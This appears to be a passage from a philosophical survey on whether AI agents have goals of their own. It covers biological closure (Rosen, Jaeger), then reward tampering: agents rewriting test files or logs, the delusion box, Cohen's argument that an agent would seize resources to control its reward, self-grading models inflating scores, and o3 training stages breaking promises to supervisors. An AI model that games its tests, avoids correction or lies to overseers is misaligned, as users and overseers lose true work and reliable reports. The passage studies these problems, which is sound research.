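Human goals are a clearer exception. Someone may go on hunger strike to make a government release a prisoner. The demand isn't about the striker's body, and it would be the same if the striker needed no food, although the strike would then be useless. Weber and Varela partly allow for such cases, since they quote Jonas's view that survival for its own sake isn't the point and that one has to ask "duration of what?" Perhaps only things that maintain themselves can have goals of their own, but many of those goals are about something other than self-maintenance.

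That weaker claim seems more defensible, but it limits the second consequence of Jaeger's argument. A true agent's most basic goal might be inseparable from its upkeep, but we could still state many of its other goals separately.

### Whether algorithms can reach general intelligence

Jaeger predicts that current kinds of algorithms are extremely unlikely ever to achieve general intelligence. If anyone does create artificial general intelligence, Jaeger expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

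The prediction begins with a list of seven abilities that general intelligence requires:

- reasoning
- problem solving
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous situations
- forming new ways of representing what one knows

Jaeger thinks that mathematics can capture only the first three and that algorithms can't manage the other four. Part of the prediction is true by definition. If general intelligence requires intrinsic goals, and only systems that produce themselves have them, no test score could show that an ordinary computer program is generally intelligent. The claims about common sense, ambiguity and new representations are different because they concern what a system can do.

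In 2022, Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued for a similar limit using affordances, the things an object or situation allows an agent to do. For example, a screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door shut. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce each new use from the old ones, and which uses are relevant depends on what the agent is trying to do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded that organisms can discover new affordances but algorithms can't.

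Jaeger explains the difference by saying that algorithms operate in a "small world", where people have already defined every variable and every possible problem. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is. A program that searches for what is relevant needs a defined set of possibilities to search, but defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant. Jaeger argues that an organism avoids this regress because its need to stay alive makes some things matter more than others.

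Results from 2026 count heavily against the part of the prediction about ability, which is that an algorithm can't work out what matters in a situation nobody has explained to it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but leading models scored under 1%. By late 2026, the best models had closed much of that gap.

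Jaeger could answer that these games are small worlds, since their designers fixed every rule. That answer is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved quickly since then, though they still fail many of the projects. The speed of improvement suggests that judging relevance is hard for these systems but not impossible in principle.

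The same results show very little about where goals come from. A model that discovers it must reach a certain square to win a game has worked out a goal the game's designers set, and it is playing because the testers told it to. Clients decided what the freelance projects were for. Jaeger can therefore accept all these scores and still hold that the models' goals are assigned.

Jaeger can't easily keep the link between the two claims, which is that broad ability requires a self-maintaining agent with something at stake. The models do work that Jaeger expected to need intrinsic goals, and they don't maintain themselves. This fits Bostrom's view that ability and goals can vary separately. It also weakens Jaeger's reassurance that an autonomous general intelligence with the wrong goals is extremely unlikely, because a very capable system could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal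 that somebody else gave it.

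## Rosen's closure to efficient causation and computer programs

Maturana and Varela said that a cell makes its own parts. Robert Rosen, who began publishing on the same problem in 1958, asked what makes the parts that make the others. Enzymes make most of a cell's molecules, but they wear out and have to be replaced, and whatever makes the new ones wears out too. In a factory this chain soon leads outside, to a repair technician or a supplier of spare parts, but a cell has no technician.

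Rosen's answer was that the parts of an organism make one another. *Closure to efficient causation, computability and artificial life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) treats this part of his work as uncontroversial. His further claim that no computer program can model such a system is controversial. If that claim were right, it might explain why a program can't have goals in the way an organism does.

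### Making the makers

Rosen used two of Aristotle's four kinds of cause, the material and the efficient. For example, the enzyme glucokinase turns glucose and ATP, a molecule that carries energy, into glucose 6-phosphate and ADP. The glucose and ATP are the material cause of the products, and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Similarly, if b = f(a), then a is the material cause of b and f is the efficient cause.

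A system is closed to efficient causation when it makes every efficient cause inside it, though materials such as glucose can still come from outside. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) explains why Rosen thought this closure separated biology from physics. A physicist can explain a planet's position by an earlier position and a law of motion, but can say little about why that law holds. A biologist can explain that a cell contains the enzyme glucokinase because the cell made it.

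Rosen called the model an (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, rebuild it in ordinary set notation and point out that "repair" really means replacement. It has three steps:

1. Metabolism is a map f from A to B, where A is the set of possible inputs and B is the set of possible products. It combines the work of all the enzymes, so f(a) = b.
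2. Repair is a map Φ from B to the set of maps from A to B. It takes the products b and returns the metabolism, so Φ(b) = f.
3. Replication is a map β that produces the repair map, so β(f) = Φ.

The third step seems to need a fourth, to produce β, and so on forever. Rosen noticed that a product b of the metabolism may already determine β. Evaluation at b turns any repair map Φ into Φ(b), the metabolism that Φ makes from b. If no two repair maps make the same metabolism from b, this operation can be reversed, going from the metabolism f back to the one Φ that makes it. The reverse operation is β. It depends only on b, which the metabolism already produces, so the chain ends inside the system.

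This works only if the equation Φ(b) = f has exactly one solution Φ, which Letelier and colleagues call a very demanding condition. Rosen usually assumed that any map from A to B could be a metabolism, but they show that the set of admissible maps must be far smaller. They also complain that Rosen never gave a concrete example, even a purely mathematical one, and they supply the first, using simple arithmetic.

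### A closed system with seven numbers

A small example uses the numbers from 0 to 6. Multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 1. Each metabolism must multiply its input by a fixed number k. Each repair map must multiply the metabolism's output by a fixed number c and use the result as the metabolism's multiplier.

Suppose the metabolism is "multiply by 3" and the food is 2. The product is 6. The repair map has c = 4, and 4 × 6 = 24 becomes 3, so repair returns "multiply by 3", which is the metabolism again. For replication, the system has to recover c from the product and the metabolism alone. These are the possibilities:

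| Repair multiplier c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism it makes from the product 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only c = 4 gives 3, so the product and the metabolism together determine the repair map. Only the food comes from outside, since the metabolism makes the product, the product and the repair map make the metabolism, and the product and the metabolism make the repair map.

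Replication requires the restriction on repair maps. If a repair map could assign any of the seven metabolisms to each of the seven products, 7⁶ = 117,649 maps would turn 6 into "multiply by 3", because they could turn the other six products into any metabolism. The system could not recover the right map from among these. Replication also fails if the product is 0, since every allowed repair map turns 0 into "multiply by 0".

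The loop depends on its surroundings even though it produces all its own efficient causes. If the food changes from 2 to 3, the product becomes 2, and repair returns "multiply by 1" instead of "multiply by 3". Closure also doesn't determine which metabolism the system has. With food 2 and c = 4, repair returns whichever multiplier from 1 to 6 the system started with, because 4 × 2 = 8, which equals 1 modulo 7, so a system that multiplies by 5 is as closed as one that multiplies by 3.

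An example like this shows that closure is mathematically possible, but it doesn't describe a biological system. Mossio and colleagues make the same point about Letelier's arithmetic example. They also note that Letelier's group tried a simple chemical network and conceded that the attempt failed.

### From maps to molecules

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, think Rosen's account is too abstract to guide research, because Rosen requires a cell to make its efficient causes but doesn't explain how to find them. They suggest looking for constraints. Something is a constraint on a process over a given period if it affects the process but the process doesn't change it.

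An inclined plane is a constraint on a ball rolling down it because it directs the ball, and the rolling neither builds the plane nor keeps it in place. An enzyme is a constraint on a reaction that takes a fraction of a second, because it directs the reaction and the reaction leaves the enzyme unchanged. Over several days, however, the enzyme decays and the cell replaces it, so on that timescale the enzyme is also a product of the cell's processes.

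A system has *closure of constraints* when its constraints depend on one another for their existence and help maintain one another, as a cell's membrane and enzymes do. Montévil and Mossio borrow from Stuart Kauffman the idea that energy does useful work only when something constrains its release. In an engine, the constraints are the cylinder and piston, which engineers made, whereas a cell uses some of its energy to rebuild the constraints that let it use energy.

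This version gives biologists something to test and makes clear that the constraints form the loop. It also offers a way to draw a boundary around an organism by finding which constraints maintain one another.

Another difficulty concerns Rosen's third step, β(f) = Φ. Mossio and colleagues associate f with enzymes and Φ with nucleic acids such as DNA. On that reading, the equation means that a cell uses enzymes as raw material for DNA. But enzymes help to make DNA without becoming part of it.

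The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr replaced metabolism and repair with processes that are easier to find in a cell. In his *fabrication–assembly systems*, fabrication makes components, such as the chain of amino acids that will become an enzyme, and assembly turns them into working machinery, as when the chain folds into shape. The model also represents instructions separately from the machinery that reads them. A gene specifies which protein the machinery will make, and the same machinery can make a different protein by reading a different gene. *A Matter of Time* describes such a system as closed to efficient causation but open to formal causation, where a formal cause is the pattern that specifies what gets made.

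Cells offer slight support for specifying an agent's goals separately from its environment. Even a cell has one part, the genetic sequence, that someone can write down and replace without describing the rest. But the sequence's effect still depends on the machinery that reads it.

### Rosen's claim about computers

Rosen argued that a system closed to efficient causation has no computable model. He called a model computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealization of a computer, could take a description of the input and stop with the right answer after a finite number of steps.

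In a closed loop, each part is both a maker and a product. Rosen thought a computable model would have to treat these roles as separate states of the system. But once they are separate, the maker would need its own maker, which would also have two roles to separate, and so on. The description would never end, so no program could finish computing it.

Mossio and colleagues reply by writing the loop down in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute. In this language everything is a function, and any function can take any other as its input, including itself. Writing "fA" for "f applied to A", Rosen's three steps become:

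- fA = B
- ΦB = f
- Bf = Φ

Here B plays the part of β. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

which defines f in terms of itself. The lambda calculus has a standard way to deal with this. It contains an operator, Y, such that YG = G(YG) for any function G. If G is the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. A short, finite formula therefore describes what Rosen took to be an endless regress. Mossio and colleagues also solve a slightly different set of equations that Rosen used in the proof itself.

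A computer that tries to run this particular f never gets started, because to find out what f does, it must first find out what f does to A. Mossio and colleagues offer this f only as proof that a solution exists, and say there are unlimited others. One simple solution uses three functions that ignore their inputs. f returns B, B returns Φ, and Φ returns f. These functions satisfy all three equations, a programmer can write them in three lines, and every call ends immediately.

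The three-line program answers Rosen's objection about endless computation, but it also shows how little the equations require. Nothing in the program wears out, and no function makes another, since each only returns a function the programmer already wrote.

### The replies

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) give the most recent defense of Rosen in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They object that Mossio's group allows computations that never stop. They argue that if every computation has to stop, deciding whether a closed system will complete its loop amounts to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

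That theorem doesn't support their conclusion. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but we can often tell what a particular program will do, and the three-line program stops. Programs that never stop are also ordinary, such as a web server that should keep running until somebody turns it off. Mossio and colleagues add that a theory of computation can't simply exclude such programs, because no procedure can list all and only the programs that always stop.

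Rubin and colleagues also say that the equations in the lambda calculus don't match Rosen's original scheme, though they call these conclusions provisional. At least one difference is real, since Rosen obtained β by reversing an evaluation, which requires a unique solution, whereas Mossio's equations let B act on f directly and don't need one. But the system with seven numbers does meet Rosen's requirement, and a pocket calculator can do every step in it because each is a multiplication.

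Other defenders have argued that Rosen's loop is *impredicative*, meaning that it defines something by referring to a collection that already includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's equations are impredicative, and point out that being impredicative wouldn't make them uncomputable. System F, a well-known formal language, is impredicative, and every program in it stops. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had argued that impredicative systems aren't computable, later accepted that there is no necessary connection between impredicativity and uncomputability.

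Rubin and colleagues also appeal to protein folding. They argue that a cell needs folded enzymes to maintain itself, and that enzymes can't fold into working shape outside the cell's organization. The second claim is too strong, since Christian Anfinsen showed that the enzyme ribonuclease can refold into its active form in a test tube. They also point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from shapes that experimenters had already measured, and that its predictions still don't match the measurements perfectly. These facts about AlphaFold don't show that it's impossible for a program to compute how a protein folds.

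Rosen's conjecture therefore looks false as a claim about the abstract loop. Real cells might still be uncomputable for some other reason. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the chaotic chemistry inside a cell may have no exact equivalent in a digital computer, although they admit that nobody has a formal argument for this.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "non-computable", for which Rubin and colleagues distinguish three meanings. It can mean that no algorithm generates a system's behavior, that no finite set of axioms captures everything true of the system, or that a computational description is accurate but leaves out what most needs explaining. They attribute the first two claims to Rosen and the third mainly to Maturana, Varela and later enactivists. They themselves use the term in a sense close to the third, since they accept that computers can simulate many aspects of living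 things but deny that an algorithm can fully describe how a living thing produces the conditions for its own existence.

### Simulating closure and having it

Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modeling it. In a model, the causes in the formal system have to match those in the natural one. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes its tape, and no Turing machine makes its own head. Mossio and colleagues therefore agree with Rosen that, in this sense, "life itself" isn't computable. They claim only that a computer can *simulate* closure, with the cell's machinery represented as data.

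Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues ran a simple (M,R)-system on a computer in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*. An enzyme in such a simulation is a set of numbers. The computer will keep running even if the simulated cell stops replacing its enzymes and falls apart, and the simulated enzymes cannot repair the computer's power supply if it fails.

As a defender of digital life could point out, the numbers are physical too. They are patterns of electric charge in a memory chip, and some of these patterns cause others. But the processor carries out every step, directing the patterns much as the inclined plane directs the ball, and the patterns do nothing to maintain the processor. The same is true of Orseau and Ring's pattern with a "heart", at least when an ordinary computer runs the grid.

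Organisms also depend on things they don't make. A bacterium in a pond needs the banks that hold the water, so closure can't reasonably require a system to make every constraint that affects it. But a bacterium makes the enzymes that carry out its reactions, whereas a simulated bacterium doesn't make the processor that carries out its computations.

### Closure takes time, and it isn't yet agency

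Rosen's diagrams don't represent time. *A Matter of Time*, by Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson, argues that closure in a physical system has to unfold over time, because its parts work, decay and get replaced at different rates. Suppose an enzyme lasts ten hours, and the cell begins making a replacement as soon as the enzyme is in place. If that takes two hours, the loop continues. If it takes twelve, and the cell needs the old enzyme to finish making the new one, the loop stops permanently. The diagram is the same in both cases.

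López-Díaz and Gershenson assign a characteristic time to each process in a fabrication–assembly system and add two processes, one for sensing and one for response. They then remove parts of the diagram to see what each contributes. Without sensing and response, the system still makes all its own makers, but it can't adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. They call such a system autonomous, but not an agent.

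They separate four conditions:

- *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the constraints it depends on while matter and energy flow through it.
- *Goal-directedness* means that its organization favors changes that keep it viable.
- *Agency* means that it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of what may happen, using an organization that it produces and maintains itself.
- *Open-endedness* means that it can change what it is able to sense, do and treat as relevant.

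A system can sense and respond without regenerating itself, as a thermostat does. Chemists have made polymer vesicles, tiny artificial sacs, that grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson don't consider them fully closed or count them as agents. A system can therefore reproduce without being closed, and closure alone wouldn't make it an agent.

The coding agent plans several steps ahead and revises its plans when a command fails, so it seems to meet the third condition. It doesn't fully meet it, because it doesn't produce the organization that does the planning. This is partly a matter of definition, since López-Díaz and Gershenson set out to explain biological agency, not the kind engineers usually mean. They don't require living material, though, and they allow that an artificial system could qualify. The measurements they propose are preliminary, and they have no complete mathematics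 for open-endedness.

### Testing the coding agent

The paper's test for closure has six steps, which apply to the coding agent as follows:

1. Choose a phenomenon, a boundary and a period. Here the phenomenon is the agent's continued work on programming tasks over a month, and the boundary includes the model, the harness and the agent's files.
2. Separate constraints from faster processes. Commands and replies come and go in seconds, while the weights, harness and hardware stay the same.
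3. Map what produces or maintains each constraint, including anything outside the boundary.
4. Disable each constraint and check that the work fails in the expected way, and not just from general damage.
5. See whether the system restores the constraint without outside help.
6. Repeat the test with other boundaries and periods.

Most of the answers are clear from how people build such agents:

| What directs the agent's work | What makes or maintains it | Does the agent make it? |
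|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider, through training | No |
| Harness | Software developers, and the user who installs it | No |
| Processors, memory and power supply | Manufacturers and data-center technicians | No |
| Instructions and permissions | The user | No |
| Operators who pay for, restart and supervise it | Their own bodies and the society they live in | No |
| A script that runs the tests after every edit | The agent | Yes |
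| Notes in the memory file | The agent | Yes |

The table omits electricity because closure allows energy to come from outside, as food does for an organism. The equipment that delivers the electricity in a usable form is a constraint, and the agent doesn't make that either.

The script is a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense because it directs later work and doesn't change while it runs. If someone deletes it, the agent may well write another. But the script depends on the weights and the harness, and neither depends on the script, so the dependencies form a chain that begins outside the agent instead of the loop that closure requires.

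A note in the memory file can come a little closer if it contains an instruction to copy the note into a new file at the end of each session. The note then directs the process that preserves it, but everything else in that process comes from outside, so the note is more like a virus in a cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count a virus as autonomous by itself, because it relies on its host to make most of what it needs.

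Deleting the harness gives a different result. On the rented server, the agent stops until the user reinstalls it. Anthropic's managed agents can continue after a crash with a new harness, but the company's engineers built the system that makes this possible. (Some agents do write parts of their own harnesses, which changes one row of the table but not the rows for weights and hardware.)

The paper also proposes an index of closure, which is roughly the share of a system's interpreting parts that the system makes itself, weighted by how much its survival depends on each part. If the weights, the harness, the operating system and the script counted equally, the agent would score 1/4, since it makes only the script. But losing the script delays the agent by a few minutes, while losing any of the others stops it. If each of those counted 33 times as much as the script, the score would fall to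 1/100. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting the evidence for each part separately, which is more informative here because the score depends heavily on the weighting.

Widening the boundary to include the provider would bring in the training of the weights and the staff who do it. But the provider still buys many of its parts from other companies. Even if some larger organization were closed, closure would be a property of that organization, not of the agent on the server.

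Rubin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI agents in general. They acknowledge that tool use, lasting memory and training on human feedback all create loops that older programs lacked. But these loops carry information and don't rebuild the machinery that makes them possible.

### What the dispute decides about goals

People make the coding agent's weights, harness and hardware, so the agent isn't closed to efficient causation, whether or not closure has a computable model. If Rosen was right, no program can fully reproduce an organism. If Mossio and colleagues are right, a program can simulate one, but running the simulation doesn't make the computer self-maintaining. In either case, the user can still ask the agent for a program that passes its tests, so the dispute over computability doesn't affect whether someone can state a present-day agent's goal separately from the environment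 that sustains the agent.

People can also state a goal that no computer could check in general. The user might ask for a program that stops on every possible input. This request is clear and doesn't mention the agent or its server, but by Turing's theorem no scoring program could judge every submission correctly. A goal can therefore be written down even when non-computability limits how well a machine can score it.

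The system with seven numbers has the opposite combination. Everything it does is easy to compute, but if we say that its goal is to maintain itself, nobody can apply that goal without first describing the system. Maintaining itself means remaining "multiply by 3" for one such system and "multiply by 5" for another.

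## Reward tampering

An agent can tamper with its reward to raise its score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent that can write to its test file can rewrite the expected answers so that a broken program passes. An agent can also change the information that the scorer receives.

Theorists of embedded agency can cite reward tampering as evidence that no real agent has a goal separate from its environment. Defenders of separate goals can reply that someone left one mechanism within the agent's reach, and that the user could run the tests where the agent can't alter them.

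### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau proposed the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own observations. The box corrupts the inputs to the reward rule without changing the rule itself. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for every minute in which its camera shows a tidy room. With the box, the camera can show a tidy room all day while the real one fills with dirt, and the robot still receives the full reward under the rule its designers wrote.

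Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can harm itself by falsifying the inputs that determine its reward if it also uses those inputs to make decisions. A robot that blinds itself this way may fail to notice that its battery is running down. If the reward rule has its own camera, the robot can fool that camera and keep its own view, so it has more reason to tamper. A coding agent that sends a false log to the user's testing machine is in this second position, because it can still read the true log.

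Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) simulated several kinds of tampering in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. ("Wireheading" is a common name for tampering, after experiments that put wires into animals' brains.) They ran an approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds with walls, reward dispensers and a blue tile. Depending on the version, stepping on the tile replaced the reward with the largest number the program allowed, rewrote the reward rule, or made every square look like gold. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while weaker ones sometimes failed to. This is roughly what we would expect, since the tile put a huge reward within reach of a program that maximizes reward.

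### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what an agent has reason to tamper with. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

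For the coding agent, two of the paths are:

- command → program → score
- command → test file → score

The user wants the agent to raise its score by the upper path. Everitt and colleagues call taking the lower path reward function tampering, and they call cases like the delusion box RF-input tampering. For example, if the tests read the program's output from a log, the agent could write the right lines directly into the log without touching the test file. Copying the expected answers into the program, as some agents did in Gabor and colleagues' experiment, is neither kind of tampering, because it leaves both the test file and the log intact.

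Nothing about the server itself marks the test file as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues say that identifying this kind of tampering requires more than a standard model of states and actions. Someone also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it should match the intended task.

If the agent's goal were only to make the tests pass, editing the test file would be a good way to achieve it. We call the edit tampering because the user wanted a working program, and can say so without mentioning the file. Tampering is therefore evidence that the mechanism for specifying an agent's goal can't be separated from its environment, but calling it tampering assumes that the goal can largely be stated without reference to that environment.

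### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any of their own code. The agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores those predictions with the reward function it has *now*. An ordinary agent at step k maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state at a later step t, and Θ_t is the reward function in place at that step. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative *current-RF optimization*, and it maximizes

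Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose an agent's program passes 4 of its 10 tests. In the next hour, the agent can either fix some bugs, so that the program passes 7, or rewrite the test file, so that it passes all 10. An ordinary agent prefers to rewrite the file. If the agent instead judges both plans by the current test file, fixing bugs raises the score to 7 and rewriting the file leaves it at 4. The agent then fixes the bugs because it gains nothing by editing the file, even though the file is as easy to edit as before.

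The agent will choose tomorrow's actions using tomorrow's version of the file. If it takes this into account, it still has a reason to keep the file as it is, even when the user wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially adds 1 for each rock and subtracts 1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip either sign itself by stepping on a tile.

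| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward arrives | Makes both signs positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans around future changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn which reward function the user intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

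The rock collector pursues the goal it was given, which is the wrong one, so it avoids correction rather than tampering by flipping signs. The agent in the last row does better only if it correctly understands how the user's behavior relates to what the user wants. Its incentive to get that information might also be strong enough that it would interrogate the user by force.

The remedy assumes, among other things, that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The coding agent's test file isn't private if colleagues read it or a release system uses it to decide which programs to ship. The agent could then have a reason to edit the file that is unrelated to its score. This problem is to be expected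 with embedded agents, because a reward function in a real machine is a physical object with effects of its own.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Majha and colleagues object that the agent's beliefs are also stored in memory, where a capable agent could edit them. An agent that judges its plans by its current way of forming beliefs would have no reason to edit them, provided that its predictive model is private too. But the reward function must also read those beliefs correctly. If one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function would favor the opposite behavior. De Blanc's agents had a similar problem when their description of the world changed.

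Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption, though seemingly simpler, will keep protecting the scorer as agents become more capable.

### The box and the camera

These remedies require a reward function that the agent can consult, but many agents see only the rewards and have to infer what produces them. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that an agent treat rewards as evidence about which utility function to maximize, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such evidence is fundamentally ambiguous. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

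Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for a general audience in The Decoder. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, and from then on the agent tries to control the camera's input.

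The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box averages 0.6, the agent expects 1,000 more steps, and it gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance. The test takes one step, and the agent loses at most 0.6 by running it. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can use the paper to get an extra 0.4 on each later step, or about 400 in total. One percent of that is 4, so the agent runs the test. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain would be 0.4, and the agent wouldn't run it. One possible remedy is therefore to build agents that plan only a short way ahead. Cohen and colleagues discuss this and other remedies, such as training agents to imitate people, and have concerns about all of them.

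Their argument then leads to a much larger danger. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make that less likely. It would end up competing with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. The full argument needs six assumptions, which say roughly that a sufficiently advanced agent:

- forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does
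- plans rationally, and so tests hypotheses when the answer is worth the cost
- has no strong built-in bias toward the box over the camera
- can run the test without risking much reward
- could in principle gain enough power to secure its reward
- would beat people in a contest for that power

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses deliberately optimistic personal estimates of the probability that humanity avoids this outcome in various ways, and still arrives at a 39% chance of catastrophe.

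Critics told Cohen that an agent may earn a lot of reward without ever trying to. A chess program, for example, can just try to win at chess. Cohen concedes this for chess but asks about an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games and gets 50 tries at each. He argues that to do well, the agent has to work out what produces the score, and that once it has learned to do that, it would discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. The claim about learning what produces the score is convincing, but the claim that the agent would extend this strategy is less so, because someone who works out how a game awards points doesn't usually go on to tamper with the scoreboard.

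The assumption about bias also looks weak for present coding agents. They receive their goal as a sentence, and their training on a large amount of human writing gives good evidence that "make the program pass its tests" isn't a request to change the word on the screen. But a model that interprets the request correctly may still not do what the user meant.

### When models grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) give simple conditions under which an agent always does better by tampering with its reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent can always take an action that manipulates the measurement and yields an expected reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1. They prove that under these conditions tampering now is better than working now by at least 1 − r, however much the agent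 values the future.

Suppose the coding agent's reward in each session is the share of tests that pass. Honest work averages 0.6, editing the test file always gives a reward of 1, and each session counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

- Edit the file in every session: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10
- Work honestly once, then edit the file from then on: 0.6 + (0.9 × 10) = 9.6
- Always work honestly: 0.6 × 10 = 6

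Editing immediately is worth 0.4 more, which is 1 − r. The proof is a few lines long, and the conditions nearly contain the conclusion, so the lemma is most useful as a list of conditions to prevent. If the user notices the first edit and ends the project, editing is worth 1 and honest work is worth 6. If the user runs an untouched copy of the tests on another machine, editing the file earns nothing.

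Africa and Ting then trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- **Control:** The model answers, and an external measure of quality sets the reward.
- **Honest:** The model also grades its own answer, but the grade has no effect on the reward.
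- **Selfgrade:** The model's own grade is the reward.

On summarization under Selfgrade, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, Llama reached about 0.20 on both reward and accuracy. Training on self-grades didn't always lead to poor work, since Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

Disconnecting the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation, but the amount varied widely by task. On summarization, the gap between self-grade and accuracy was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest, so most of the inflation remained. On the other two tasks, the gap under Honest was close to zero or negative.

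Some of the remaining gap may come from how accuracy was measured. For summaries, it was a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that grades itself well above its ROUGE score may still be grading accurately. The rise in self-grades also doesn't show that either model understood its situation or planned to cheat, since training directly reinforced whatever led to a high grade.

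Still, the comparison between Selfgrade and Honest is clean, because the models, tasks and prompts were the same and only the connection from grade to reward differed. The same words could describe the intended goal, a good summary, in all three conditions.

### Whether training makes models side with their grader

A model whose goal is to help its user and one whose goal is to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart by giving models false beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

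In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style attributed to the grader in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work in early trials, because a model could infer that everyone else shared it.

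The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set those other parties against one another.

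Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other's described the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
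|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though the documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

The trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model might only mean that the documents didn't work. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted the beliefs. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose.

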